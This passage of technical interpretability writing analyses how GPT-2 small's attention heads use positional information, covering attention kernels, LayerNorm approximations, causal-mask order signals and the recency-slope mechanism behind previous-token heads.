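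$$\pi_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i P_j^{\top}/8)}{\sum_{j' \le i}\exp(q_i P_{j'}^{\top}/8)} .$$

The head's attention is then

$$A_{ij} \approx \frac{\pi_{ij}\, c_{ij}}{\sum_{j' \le i} \pi_{ij'}\, c_{ij'}} .$$

If every token in the row were the same, the content weights would be equal and cancel, leaving $A_{ij} = \pi_{ij}$. The kernel is therefore the attention pattern the head would have on a text made of one repeated token. Of the six terms in the split, the kernel contains $T^{p}$, $T^{pp}$ and $T^{ep}$, and the content weight contains the other three.

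The formula also gives the content weight needed to override position. If the kernel gives 20% to the previous token and 1% to a token ten places back, the distant token needs a content weight 20 times as large to receive equal attention. This requires a score lead of $8 \ln 20$, or about 24. In L0H1, identical tokens can easily exceed this lead.

Gibson computed the kernels of all twelve first-layer heads at query position 500, with " the" as the current token, and found three shapes:

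| Kernel | Heads | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Local | L0H3, L0H4, L0H7 | about five tokens |
| Slowly decaying | L0H0, L0H1, L0H2, L0H6, L0H8, L0H9, L0H10 | about 50 tokens |
| Nearly uniform | L0H5, L0H11 | the whole text so far |

The three local heads have the steepest bias slopes. The current token has little influence on the kernels, so we can describe a head's kernel without specifying which token is attending.

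The kernels also change little when query and key move together, so that $\pi_{i+m,\,j+m} \approx \pi_{ij}$. The heads therefore attend by relative position, which GPT-2 small does not receive directly as input. Both position terms contribute to this. A linear bias term has the same slope everywhere, so shifting it only adds a constant, which softmax removes. The position–position term can be shift-invariant because the position table nearly is. Thornton found that over 64 positions the dot product of two rows of the table depends almost entirely on their offset. Thornton measured the table before the head's weights act on it, so the result shows only that a head could form a shift-invariant kernel from it. The three local heads help to join word pieces such as "sap" and "iens", and a kernel that moves with the query lets them do this in the same way anywhere in the text.

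### Counting the tokens a kernel covers

The effective token count turns the width of a kernel into one number:

$$\mathrm{ETC}_i = \frac{1}{\sum_{j} \pi_{ij}^2} .$$

A kernel that divides its weight equally among $m$ tokens has $m$ squared weights of $1/m^2$ each, so its count is exactly $m$. Many heads in later layers use the start of the text as an attention sink, so the sum should leave out the first five or so positions, and the kernel should be rescaled over the rest.

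For a head with a perfectly straight recency slope, the count follows from the slope. If each step back multiplies the kernel by a constant $r$, then far enough into a text the weight at offset $d$ is $(1-r)\,r^d$, and

$$\mathrm{ETC} = \frac{1+r}{1-r} .$$

A count of five requires $r = 2/3$. The current token then gets 33% of the weight, the previous token 22%, and the token before that 15%. The five nearest tokens get 87% in total. The position score has to fall by $8 \ln 1.5$, or about 3.2, with each step back. It needs to fall this steeply only near the query, because 30 steps back the weight is already about 5 millionths of the current token's. The real head L0H7 has a less regular kernel, but it gives the previous token 19% of its attention on random text, which is close to the 22% in this idealized case.

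By the same calculation, the previous token's share is $r(1-r)$, which is never more than one quarter and always less than the current token's share. Making the slope steeper beyond $r = 1/2$ doesn't help, because the extra attention goes to the current token. A straight recency slope can therefore produce a good local head, but only a poor previous-token head. L2H2 and L4H11, whose previous-token shares are 0.485 and 0.988, must have something else that lowers the current token's score or singles out offset 1.

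The count doesn't measure offset. A head that always attends to the current token and one that always attends to the previous token both have a count of one. It's still useful for a quick survey of the whole model. At query position 512, local kernels are especially common in layers 2 and 3 (the third and fourth layers), which contain most of the approximate previous-token heads in the working set. Layer 1 has more kernels that decay slowly or are nearly uniform. For every layer after layer 0, the survey replaces $P_j$ with the average key at each position over about 500 web texts, so these kernels are estimated from running the model, not read from its weights.

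The effective token count also shows how far one can trust a kernel on a particular text. The denominator in the formula for $A_{ij}$ is a weighted average of content weights. If the earlier tokens were independent draws from one distribution, and their content weights had variance $v$, the variance of this average would be about

$$v \sum_j \pi_{ij}^2 = \frac{v}{\mathrm{ETC}} .$$

The standard deviation of the denominator is about 14% of a single content weight's when the count is 50, and 45% when it is five. Gibson uses this argument to treat the denominators of six slowly decaying heads as nearly constant and to combine the six into a single summary of the preceding text. This doesn't work for L0H3, L0H4 and L0H7. Their kernels describe their average behaviour, but a few nearby words can change the pattern a good deal in any one row.

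### What LayerNorm costs

The six-term formula is exact because it keeps the true divisors, but none of its terms is purely positional, since the token at $j$ still affects the divisor $\sigma_j$. Kamoda and colleagues allow for this by plotting the position–position term three times, using the average, largest and smallest divisors across all tokens in the vocabulary.

*Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) uses a similar split between token and position in models that match images with captions. The split is exact in versions without LayerNorm, but with LayerNorm it is only approximate and is given only for the first layer.

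In GPT-2 small, the length of $e_t + p_j$ at a fixed position varies by about 20% either way from token to token. An error of that size in the whole position score would matter, so Gibson arranges the approximation to apply it to something smaller. Leaving out the key bias, which has no effect, the key becomes

$$k_j = \frac{(e_{t_j}+p_j)W_K}{\sigma_j} \;\approx\; \underbrace{\frac{(e_{t_j}+p_i)W_K}{\sigma(e_{t_j}+p_i)}}_{E} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{(p_j-p_i)W_K}{\sqrt{(|p_j|^2+C^2)/768}}}_{P} .$$

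The first part treats the key token as if it were at the query position $i$, so it depends on the token but not on $j$. The second part corrects for the difference between the two positions. It doesn't depend on the token, because the constant $C$, the midpoint of the range of token embedding lengths, replaces the token's actual embedding length. At $j = i$ the second part is zero and the formula is exact. For nearby keys, $p_j - p_i$ is small, so a 20% error in its divisor has little effect. The first part is also accurate there, since the lengths of position vectors change slowly.

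Gibson tested the approximation on 100 random texts from OpenWebText. It typically placed about 5% of a head's attention on different tokens than the true pattern did. The published plot covers the six slowly decaying heads but not the three local ones, L0H3, L0H4 and L0H7. A rough calculation suggests that the approximation should also work well for the local heads. With a slope of 3.2 per token, the position score five tokens back is 16 below that of the current token. A 20% error in this difference would change the attention to that earlier token by a factor of about 1.5, but the token gets only around 4% of the total. Running Gibson's test on the local heads would check this.

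*Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* uses average divisors throughout, which is a cruder approximation. In its worked example, the approximate scores were 0.5 to 1 too low for every key. Most of that error is harmless because adding the same amount to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax.

The error from this crude method depends on the query's position in the window. For the slowly decaying heads, with " the" as the current token, the position part of the exponent is close to 0 for keys around position 500 and about 5 for keys around position 1,000. A 15% error in the divisor barely changes a value near 0, but it changes 5 by 0.75, which roughly doubles or halves the attention. If L0H7 behaves the same way, the OpenWebText check at position 500 was done where LayerNorm causes the least error, and a check near the end of the window would be a harder test.

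The model also seems to lose little when token and position are kept apart. In the same analysis, zeroing all but the 60 most active columns of the position table left the model's prediction error almost unchanged. Removing the token embeddings from the 30 or so most positional columns slightly reduced the error.

The factorisation explains a head only if the content part of a token's key stays the same wherever the token stands. Without that condition, it can be made exact for any head in any layer by choosing a fixed vector $P_j$ for each position and labelling the rest of the key as content. The condition nearly holds in layer 0, where a key contains one token, one position and a shared divisor. From layer 1 onwards, the residual stream also holds the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs, which mix tokens with positions. It may also hold kinds of position that depend on the text, such as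 the number of the current sentence. The raw position table no longer describes everything a head can use to locate a token, so the first step in a later layer is to find out what position signal reaches the head.

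## Tracing the position signal that later heads read

The first layer's heads and MLP change the residual stream substantially before any later head reads it. Song and Zhong found that GPT-2's vectors before and after the first layer are nearly orthogonal, and that the vectors' average length grows more than a hundredfold over the model. If we put raw table rows through L2H2's QK circuit, as we did for L0H7, we would test the head on an input it never receives. The right input is the extended positional embedding, the part of the residual stream at a given layer that depends on position.

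### Measuring the extended embedding

The simplest method is to run the model on a text made of one token repeated 1,024 times. The token is the same everywhere, so any difference between two positions must come from position. If $h_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$ just before the layer of interest, the extended positional embedding is

$$m_i = h_i - \frac{1}{1024}\sum_{j=0}^{1023} h_j .$$

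Subtracting the mean over positions removes what all positions share, including most of the repeated token's effect. Just before layer 0, where $h_i = e + p_i$, the result is the position table minus its mean. Averaging the result over 100 different repeated tokens changes it very little, so one token is usually enough.

A second method uses the weights alone. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* defines the "effective positional encoding" as the table row plus the first MLP's response to it:

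$$\mathrm{EPE}_i = p_i + \mathrm{MLP}(p_i) .$$

To check this against real tokens, the same paper measures what adding the row changes:

$$N_i = \big[e + p_i + \mathrm{MLP}(e + p_i)\big] - \big[e + \mathrm{MLP}(e)\big] .$$

The median cosine between $\mathrm{EPE}_i$ and $N_i$ is above 0.82 at every position tested, and above 0.99 at the first. The match is good, but a cosine of 0.82 leaves about a third of the squared length of $N_i$ unexplained. The test texts were also only 40 tokens long, about 4% of the model's context window.

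More importantly, both formulas leave out the first layer's attention. With attention and normalization included, the median cosine at the first position drops to 0.76. The comparison isn't meaningful at other positions, because attention there mixes in information from earlier tokens.

Later layers seem to read the processed signal rather than the raw rows. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of a text give an average of 56% of their attention to the first position. Swapping the effective encodings of the first two positions reduces this to 3.5%, while swapping their raw rows leaves it at 56%.

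Song and Zhong's averaging method works on ordinary text and includes attention. It splits the vector for text $c$ at position $t$ into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean over all texts and positions. The position part $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the mean over texts at position $t$, minus $\mu$, and the context part $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the mean over positions in text $c$, minus $\mu$. The residual is what remains. The position part is large in GPT-2. Averaged over layers, its size relative to the vectors with $\mu$ subtracted is 0.84 on web text, compared with 0.14 in Llama 2, a model with rotary embeddings.

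The same split applies to attention scores. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the part of the score that comes from position in both the query and the key is highest at the current token for over 80% of query positions. Because this part changes smoothly with position, nearby tokens also get high scores, which is enough to explain why a head attends locally.

| Method | Text needed | First layer's attention | Main weakness |
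|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated token | one token, 1,024 times | included | every token has duplicates |
| Table row plus MLP response | none | left out | covers only the first layer's MLP |
| Average over texts | thousands of ordinary texts | included | hides position signals that vary with the text |

For a head such as L2H2, averaging over texts is the safest choice, and using a repeated token is a quick way to check the result. Nobody seems to have compared all three methods at the same layer, although doing so would take little more than a few runs of the model.

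### A second helix

At layer 2, the extended embeddings from the repeated-token method again form a helix. Its three main directions span nearly the same space as those of the position table, with angles of 8°, 9° and 10° between the two spaces. But the two helices follow different curves through that space, so a given position has a different vector on each. A QK circuit that selects the right neighbour on one helix could easily fail to do so on the other.

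This is compatible with the near-orthogonality that Song and Zhong report, since two vectors can lie in the same three-dimensional space and still be perpendicular. Their figure also covers the whole residual stream, including token content. The new embeddings are also sparser, for unknown reasons, with about a third as many entries far from zero.

### Blurring the position table

If later heads depended on the fine detail of the table, removing that detail should stop them from working. One can test this by replacing each row with the average of its block of ten rows, so that positions 410 to 419, for example, all have the same vector. The averaged table still gives a token's rough position in the window, but not the order of tokens within a block.

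On a 50-token stretch of web text, the attention patterns of the main previous-token heads (L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11) look almost the same with the blurred table as with the original. The model's predictions also change very little with blocks of 5, 10 or 20 rows, and only start to break down with blocks of 50 to 100. In a prompt where the model has to repeat a phrase containing "apple" and "orange", it still gives the right word a probability above 99%.

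A short calculation shows how surprising this is. Suppose a head gets all its position information from the blurred rows, and can somehow ignore the current token. If there are $r$ earlier tokens in the current block, the head can't distinguish them by position, so the previous token gets a share of $1/r$ on average. If the current token is the first in its block, the ten tokens of the preceding block are tied. Averaged over a whole block, the best possible previous-token share is

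$$\frac{1}{10}\left(\frac{1}{10} + \sum_{r=1}^{9}\frac{1}{r}\right) \approx 0.29 .$$

With the original table, L2H2 and L4H11 both give the previous token a much larger share of their attention than this. If their patterns barely change with the blurred table, both heads must have another source of information about token order. But the evidence that they barely change is a visual comparison on one text. Measuring $D_1$ with the blurred table over many texts would give much firmer evidence.

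Most first-layer heads also change little, but L0H4 and L0H7 are clear exceptions, as expected from their kernels. L0H7 reaches back only about five tokens, so it depends on differences between neighbouring rows, whereas a head that reaches back about 50 tokens does not. For such a head, in the idealised straight-slope case, a token nine places back still gets 70% of the weight of the current one, so making all ten equal has little effect. L0H3 is as local as L0H7 and should change too, but it didn't stand out on a first look at the plots.

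When the position table is blurred, the first MLP can't restore the missing order within a block. It processes each position separately, so it responds to the blurred row in the same way at all ten positions. The token embeddings differ, but they don't encode which token came first. The only other difference between neighbouring positions is that the causal mask lets the later one attend to one more token, so order within a block must come from the mask, through attention.

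This argument applies only to the altered model. The original model still has the fine detail in its table and may well use it, with the mask as a second source of the same information. The experiment shows that later heads can work without the detail, but not that they normally ignore it.

### How a causal mask can supply order

A transformer can learn word order with no position vectors at all, as long as it has a causal mask. To see how, take a head that attends evenly to every token so far, and suppose each token contributes a value vector of length one, at right angles to the others. After $n$ tokens the head's output is their average, $a_n$. Two such averages share all the tokens up to the earlier position, and their similarity is

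$$\cos(a_m, a_n) = \sqrt{m/n} \qquad (m \le n) .$$

Outputs at nearby positions are therefore more similar than outputs further apart. A later head that compares these averages scores recent positions higher without a position table. The length of the average also indicates position, since it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

*Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) emphasises this shrinking. It tests a randomly initialised model with frozen weights and random input vectors, so neither training nor language can contribute. A probe (a small network trained to read position from the model's vectors) can still recover position, and its error falls as the model gets more layers.

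Similarity may be the more robust signal after training. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, scored how often the nearer of two earlier positions has the more similar vector. Random order would give about 0.5, and the token embeddings scored close to that. After one layer, the score was 0.97 to 0.99 in untrained six-layer models and 0.80 to 0.95 in trained ones. Vector lengths were less well ordered in the trained models. These models processed digit strings of at most about 22 tokens, much shorter than GPT-2's window.

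The signal is good enough for real language modelling. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) compares models trained on 1,024-token texts with and without position information. At 125 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 small, perplexity was 22.15 without position vectors and 22.04 with a learned table. ALiBi did better than both, at 19.94. Shuffling the preceding tokens raised the loss of a model without position vectors from about 4 to 11, so that model was using token order.

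To check the causal mask's role, Haviv and colleagues also trained models that fill in missing words and can attend in both directions. These models did far worse without position vectors (perplexity 147) than with them (about 4). In a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a causal mask and no position vectors, a probe found no position information at the first layer but a good deal by the fourth. This matches the layers where GPT-2 small has most of its previous-token heads, although GPT-2 small has its position table from the start.

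### Does the signal reach far enough?

The mask's signal fades as a text gets longer. By the formula above, moving back one place lowers the similarity by about 0.05 after 10 tokens, but by only 0.0012 after 418. Haviv and colleagues' probe was also most accurate near the beginning of a text.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found a similar limit in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. These models use rotary embeddings, so any trace of absolute position in their attention must come from elsewhere. Ruscio and colleagues measured how much adding absolute position improves a prediction of attention scores based on offset alone. The improvement was greatest for the first five query positions, where removing the mask eliminated 49% to 80% of it, depending on the model. The improvement was about a quarter as large over the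 next seven positions, half that over positions 12 to 24, and small after that.

If a head's scores depend only on offset and favour recent tokens, each more distant token adds less to the sum in the softmax denominator. The sum soon settles at a constant, and the head's attention no longer indicates how long the text is. This limits how well the head can track absolute position, but a previous-token head only needs the order of neighbouring tokens.

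An experiment on GPT-2 small itself gives some evidence that later heads get position through attention. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, studied how the model turns a phrase such as "The Chief Executive Officer" into "CEO". The most important head, L8H11, attends to the capital letter it should copy next. For the acronym's first letter, this requires information about which capital came first. Swapping the position embeddings of the first and third capitals made almost no difference to the head's attention.

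The researchers then took the earlier heads where attention to the first position in the text mattered, and swapped how much of it those two capitals gave. A head that attends evenly gives the first position a share of $1/n$ at the $n$th token, so the share roughly measures how far along a token is. This swap had a much larger effect. Together with the embedding swap, it moved L8H11's preference for the first letter from the first capital to the third.

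This doesn't settle how a head distinguishes neighbouring tokens. The first and third capitals were four tokens apart and near the start of the prompt, where $1/n$ changes quickly. Swapping capitals that were only two tokens apart had almost no effect.

The blurred table may get round this limit because it still holds coarse positions, which change from one block of ten tokens to the next. Seven of the twelve first-layer heads reach back about 50 tokens. As the query moves through a block, such a head can attend to one more of that block's tokens at each step, so the average position it copies increases gradually, in nearly a straight line.

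We can quantify this with a head whose kernel decreases linearly. With the original table, the average position it copies advances by one per token. With blocks of 10, it still advances by about 0.95 per token within a block, but with blocks of 100, the advance shrinks to less than 0.02 per token by the end of a block. This would explain why the model still works with blocks of 10 and 20 but starts to fail at 50 to 100, when a block becomes as long as these heads' reach. The mechanism would also work anywhere in the window, because the reach stays the same.

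This calculation assumes an idealised head, and nobody has isolated the route the position signal actually takes. A direct test would keep the blurred table and also remove within-block differences from the outputs of those seven heads, changing nothing else. If L2H2 could then no longer find the previous token, those heads would be the likely source of the order information. If it still could, the information would have to come from other first-layer heads or from attention in layer 1.

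### Position tags from layers 1 and 2

Adler and colleagues identified five early heads that write position back into the residual stream in a new form: L1H2, L1H3, L1H8, L1H10 and L2H7. For each occurrence of a word, they subtracted the head's average output for that word and examined what was left. Position accounts for 90% to 99% of the variance in this remainder. Between 61% and 67% of it is a fixed linear function of the row of the position table, so each head in effect attaches a tag with an absolute position.

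A previous-token head could make better use of a tag that encoded the offset, so Adler and colleagues checked for that too. L1H2 nearly always attends a token or two back, so an offset tag would be almost constant, but its output keeps changing as the query moves from position 8 to 191. L1H10 attends at many distances, but offset explains only 26% of the variance in its output, compared with 66% for the table row, and adds nothing once the row is known. The other three heads attend almost entirely to the first position, so their offset is the absolute position and no test of this kind can separate the two.

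It's less clear whether the tags record the key's position or the query's, and Adler and colleagues describe them both ways. The two are very hard to distinguish for L1H2, which usually attends one token back. Moving one place along the table is close to a fixed rotation, so an output that is a linear function of row $i$ is also very nearly a linear function of row $i-1$.

The three heads that attend to the first position convey position by varying how much they attend to it, since the vector there is always the same. A linear function of the table row predicts this amount with an $R^2$ of 0.91 to 0.996, but such a function can fit almost any smooth curve over position, so the fit doesn't prove that the table is the source. In L1H3 and L1H8, the share of attention on the first position falls as the text gets longer, which the mask alone could cause by letting in more competing tokens. In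 L2H7 the share rises, which more competing tokens can't explain, so this head must be reading some position signal from its input.

The tags are at least as large as the original position vectors and lie mostly in new directions. Ten directions hold 99.8% of the table's variance over positions 8 to 191, but only 0.2% to 18.8% of the variance of each head's tag. This result and the finding that the layer-2 helix stays close to the table's three main directions can both hold, because the helix directions come from all 1,024 positions. A tag that is prominent over fewer than 200 positions need not rank among the top three directions over the whole window.

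Later heads do use the tags. Removing them from the five heads' outputs raised the model's loss by 0.0117, about 38 times as much as removing the same directions from other layer-1 heads. Attention changed mostly in layer 2, where several of the approximate previous-token heads are. But the loss rose most for numbers (by 0.028) and for the beginnings of words (by 0.016), and it fell slightly for tokens that continue a word. Attention to the previous token helps join the pieces of a word, so if L2H2 and similar heads relied heavily on the tags, the loss on those continuations should have risen. The tags are probably not these heads' main source of position information, although other heads may have compensated for the removal.

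The tags hold absolute positions, so the QK circuit of a head that reads them still has to compare the query's position with the key's to find the token one place back.

### Distance from duplicate-token neurons

GPT-2 small can also subtract positions in an MLP. L0H1, L0H5 and L0H10 attend to copies of the current token. Because each value they read includes a row of the position table, their output contains an average of the copies' positions. Suppose a token occurs at position 200 and again at 500. At the second occurrence, L0H5 attends about equally to both, so the average position in its output is about 350. If the token had not occurred earlier, the average would be 500.

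Neuron 1168 in the first MLP turns this into a distance. L0H5's contribution to the neuron falls in a nearly straight line as the average position $\bar{j}$ increases. Most of the other first-layer heads attend only to the last 30 tokens or so, so their contribution depends mainly on the current position $i$, and it rises at about the same rate. Together they give

$$(a - c\,\bar{j}) + (b + c\,i) = (a + b) + c\,(i - \bar{j}) .$$

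The neuron's input therefore grows by about 1.0 for every 100 tokens of average distance to the copies. The neuron tends to fire on words that come up perhaps once a paragraph, while very common words repeat too soon to activate it.

This gives a measure of distance that isn't computed in an attention score, but it's a poor way to find the previous token. One token of distance changes the neuron's input by only about 0.01, and the neuron measures distance only when a word repeats. No one has traced which later heads use this measure, if any do.

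The neuron creates a problem for the repeated-token method of measuring extended embeddings. Every earlier token in the repeated text is a copy of the current one, so at position 1,000 the average distance to a copy is about 500, and the neuron's input is about 5 higher than it would be without duplicates. The method includes the neuron's resulting output in the position signal, though heads would rarely receive that output in ordinary text.

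## How heads in layers 1 to 3 favour the previous token

L2H2 finds the previous token by elimination. Its attention scores rise steadily with key position (a recency slope). The causal mask removes every token after the current one, and the head gives the current token a low score because that token matches itself. This leaves the previous token with the highest score. The scores of L1H0, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7 have the same features, and those of other early heads may too.

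In the first layer, a recency slope alone produced a good local head, but it never put more than a quarter of the attention on the previous token because the current token always scored highest. Self-suppression, which lowers the score of a token that matches the current one, removes that limit.

### Looking at the scores before the mask

To see how a head produces its attention pattern, one has to plot the full square of scores before the mask and softmax, including the cells where the key comes after the query. The model computes the scores in those cells too, but the mask then discards them.

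On a 50-token stretch of web text, L2H2's scores near the main diagonal increase with key position. The main diagonal itself is a dark line of low scores. For a query at position 417, the steps are roughly these:

1. Before the mask, positions 418 and 419 score higher than 416, and 416 scores higher than 415. Position 417 is out of line, with a lower score than the slope alone would give it.
2. The mask sets the scores of 418, 419 and all later positions to minus infinity.
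3. Position 416 now has the highest score, and softmax gives it the largest share of the attention.

The cells the mask discards are the most informative part of the plot. Position 418 would score lower than 416 if L2H2's score peaked one place back, but higher if the score kept rising with position. Both designs could produce the same pattern after masking, so only the scores before masking can distinguish them.

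The dark line is more likely to come from matching tokens than from matching positions, because the head also attends less to the previous token when that token repeats the current one.

### Why a slope is cheaper than a peak

A peak at offset 1 looks like the more direct solution, but it requires much larger weights. To see why, we can take the circular part of the helix that *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* describes, and ignore the rest. Suppose that each position is a point on a circle of radius 1,

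$$p_i = (\cos \omega i,\ \sin \omega i), \qquad \omega = \frac{2\pi}{200} \approx 0.031 ,$$

so that one full turn takes 200 tokens. That period is only an illustration. Scores from here on are already divided by 8, as softmax uses them, so a lead of 3 means about 20 times the attention.

A peak comes from the rotation described earlier, which points the query at the previous position. With a gain of $K$, the score is

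$$s_{ij} = K \cos\big(\omega(i-j-1)\big) .$$

The current token and the token two back both score lower than the previous token by

$$K(1-\cos\omega) \approx K\,\frac{\omega^2}{2} \approx 0.0005\,K .$$

A lead of 3 therefore needs a gain of about 6,080.

To make a slope, the query points along the circle instead, in the direction in which the position vectors move as the text advances. This is the tangent at $i$, and the score becomes

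$$s_{ij} = K\,(-\sin\omega i,\ \cos\omega i)\cdot p_j = -K \sin\big(\omega(i-j)\big) .$$

Near the query, each step back lowers the score by about $K\omega$, or $0.031K$. The same difference of 3 between neighbouring positions therefore needs a gain of only about 95, which is 64 times smaller.

The difference arises because a curve is flat at its top. Moving one step away from a peak changes the score in proportion to $\omega^2$, while moving one step along a slope changes it in proportion to $\omega$, which is a larger change because $\omega$ is small. The slope has no sharp edge, but the causal mask creates one by blocking attention to later positions.

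A large gain also amplifies errors. Token embeddings and the outputs of earlier layers aren't perfectly separate from the position directions, so some of them leak into the score. A leak of 0.0005 in the direction of the query cancels the lead of 3 with the peak, compared with about 0.031 with the slope.

LayerNorm makes the peak even less practical. All the keys near the peak score close to 6,080, so if the divisors of two keys differ by 1%, the gap between their scores shifts by about 61, which is 20 times the lead the head has to produce. With the slope, nearby keys score close to zero, and the same 1% changes the previous token's score of −3 by only 0.03. A 1% difference is a mild assumption, since the length of the input vector in the first layer varies by about 20% from token to token.

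### What a circle cannot do alone

Because the positions lie on a circle, the score falls with distance only over a limited range. With a slope of 1 per position, the gain is about 32, and the score $-32\sin(\omega(i-j))$ starts to rise again after 50 tokens. A token 150 places back scores +32, while the previous token scores −1, so in a long text such a head would attend to distant tokens and ignore recent ones. The peak also repeats once per turn of the circle.

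The head therefore also needs a position signal that keeps moving in one direction, though a weak one is enough. If a quarter of the slope came from a straight line and the rest from the circle, the highest-scoring distant token, about 140 places back, would score 11 below the previous token and receive negligible attention.

The first layer has this combination, in the straight bias term and the wave that Kamoda and colleagues found. In the later layers, the straight part could come from the drift of the helix along its axis or from the position tags that some layer-1 heads write. Adler and colleagues report that the main coordinate of the tags from L1H3 and L1H8 falls steadily from positive to negative between positions 8 and 191. A head could use a constant query to turn this coordinate into a slope, as the bias does in the first layer, although the tags are probably not the previous-token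 heads' main source of position.

### A model that does use a peak

Some models do have a previous-token head whose scores peak at the previous position. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines a small model with two layers and no MLPs, and runs it on position vectors alone, without token embeddings. For a query at position 8, the head L0H3 gives its highest score to position 7. Positions 6 and 8 come next with nearly equal scores, and all other positions score much lower. The cosine formula predicts this symmetry, whereas a slope would have given position 8 a higher score than position 7.

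Another head in the same layer peaks at offset 2. Based on position alone, it gives about 59% of its attention to the token two back, 28% to the previous token and 10% to the token three back. A recency slope with self-suppression couldn't do this, because the previous token would always score higher than the one before it. A peak is more flexible than a slope because a head can place it at any offset.

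The two-layer model's attention scores can probably peak at the previous position because its position vectors are easier to tell apart than GPT-2 small's. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* breaks the queries and keys of previous-token heads into sparse features. In the two-layer model, nearly every feature belongs to a single position, and the query feature for position 40 gives a high score to the key feature for position 39. In GPT-2 small's L4H11, each feature is spread over 10 to 20 positions, and the results for L2H2 were similar.

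Spread-out features are consistent with a slope, which needs only a gradual change from one position to the next. But they are weak evidence for a slope, because a broad peak would also produce them and the experiment couldn't rule out that longer or better training of the feature-finding network would reveal sharper features.

### How much attention the previous token gets

Suppose the slope is 1 per position and the current token loses 3 for matching itself. For L2H2 and L3H3, the largest diagonal average is two to three times the second largest. If the second largest is the one for offset 2, this corresponds to a slope between 0.7 and 1.1, so a slope of 1 is realistic. With all other influences left out, the attention in a long text is as follows:

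| Key | Score from slope | Self-penalty | Total score | Attention | Attention without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| current token | 0 | −3 | −3 | 8% | 63% |
| previous token | −1 | none | −1 | 58% | 23% |
| two back | −2 | none | −2 | 21% | 9% |
| three back | −3 | none | −3 | 8% | 3% |
| all earlier tokens | −4 or less | none | −4 or less | 5% | 2% |

The self-penalty raises the previous token's share of attention from 23% to 58%. It doesn't change the ratios among the earlier tokens, so the token two back still gets more than a third as much as the previous one. Only a steeper slope can reduce that ratio.

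A steeper slope has its own cost, because it also lowers the previous token relative to the current one. For a slope $s$ and a self-penalty $c$, the previous token's share is

$$A_{i,i-1} = \frac{e^{-s}}{e^{-c} + \dfrac{e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}} .$$

If $s$ is larger than $c$, the current token wins again. For a given penalty there is a best slope, and at that slope the share is

$$A_{\max} = \frac{1}{\left(1+e^{-c/2}\right)^2} .$$

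With no penalty on the current token, the previous token can get at most one quarter of the attention, which is the limit for a plain recency slope. A penalty of 3 raises the limit to 67%, at a slope of about 1.7. To reach L4H11's 98.8%, a head of this kind would need a penalty of about 10 and a slope of about 5. Before the scores are divided by 8, those values correspond to a penalty of 82 and a drop of 41 with every step back.

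The formula also gives rough estimates for the real heads. On random tokens, L2H2 gives 0.485 of its attention to the previous token, which requires a penalty of at least 1.7. L3H2 gives 0.408 to the previous token and 0.197 to the current one, which would follow from a slope of about 0.7 and a penalty of about 1.4. It does suppress attention to the current token, but only weakly. These estimates assume that no attention goes to the first position as an attention sink. If some does, both the slope and the penalty must be larger.

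On real text, the pattern is less regular than the table suggests. With a slope of 1, the token two back ties with the previous token if its content scores one point higher. Small differences like this would be enough to explain why the attention patterns of L2H2 and L3H3 on web text are visibly messier than L4H11's.

### Blurring position just before L2H2

If L2H2 relies on a slope in the extended positional embeddings, removing the small differences between neighbouring positions should break its previous-token pattern. Replacing the extended embeddings, measured just before layer 2, with their averages over blocks of ten positions does destroy the pattern. Applying the same averaging to the raw position table leaves the pattern almost unchanged, because the first two layers can still supply the order within each block.

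The intervention moves each position by the equivalent of at most 4.5 places along the helix, so unfamiliar input is unlikely to be the only reason L2H2 fails. The head evidently relies on fine differences between positions.

We can predict how the failure would affect the head in the table. Within a block, the earlier tokens have equal scores, as in the calculation for the raw table, so the previous token's share of attention falls from 95% at the second token of a block to 11% at the tenth. At the first token, the head attends almost entirely to the current token, because the slope puts the whole preceding block 10 points lower and the self-penalty is only 3. Averaged over the block, the previous token gets about 28% of the attention, down from 58%.

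The published result is a visual comparison of attention patterns, with no measured share of attention. Checking for this repeating sequence would be useful, because a head that failed in some other way wouldn't show it. But a head with a peak at offset 1 would also lose its pattern, so the test supports the claim that the signal comes from the extended embeddings without showing that the signal is a slope. The conclusion that it is a slope depends on the unmasked scores.

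### What the weights could show

The evidence for this mechanism in GPT-2 small consists of example plots on a web forum, mostly from a single stretch of text, and no later work seems to have replicated or corrected it. No published work explains how the weights of these six heads produce the slope, although there is such an account for the first layer.

Self-suppression is better understood in a different head, L1H5, which *The Self-Hating Attention Head* studies. In this head, "cat" attends to related words such as "dog" and "horse", but not to itself or to other copies of "cat". Replacing the position vectors or the first layer's attention output with their averages had almost no effect on this behaviour, so it depends on the tokens alone.

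The analysis splits the weight part of the QK circuit into two matrices:

$$W_{QK} = W_{\text{sym}} + W_{\text{skew}}, \qquad W_{\text{sym}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(W_{QK}+W_{QK}^{\top}\right), \quad W_{\text{skew}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(W_{QK}-W_{QK}^{\top}\right) .$$

When a token attends to itself, the query and key come from the same vector $x$. The skew part then contributes nothing, because $x W_{\text{skew}} x^{\top}$ is always zero. The symmetric part contributes

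$$x W_{\text{sym}} x^{\top} = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(x \cdot v_k)^2 ,$$

where $\lambda_k$ are its eigenvalues and $v_k$ its eigenvectors. The squares can't be negative, so a token can lower its own score through this part only along directions with negative eigenvalues. In L1H5, 33 of the 64 eigenvalues are negative. Setting them to zero or reversing their sign made tokens score higher with themselves, while related words still scored highly with each other.

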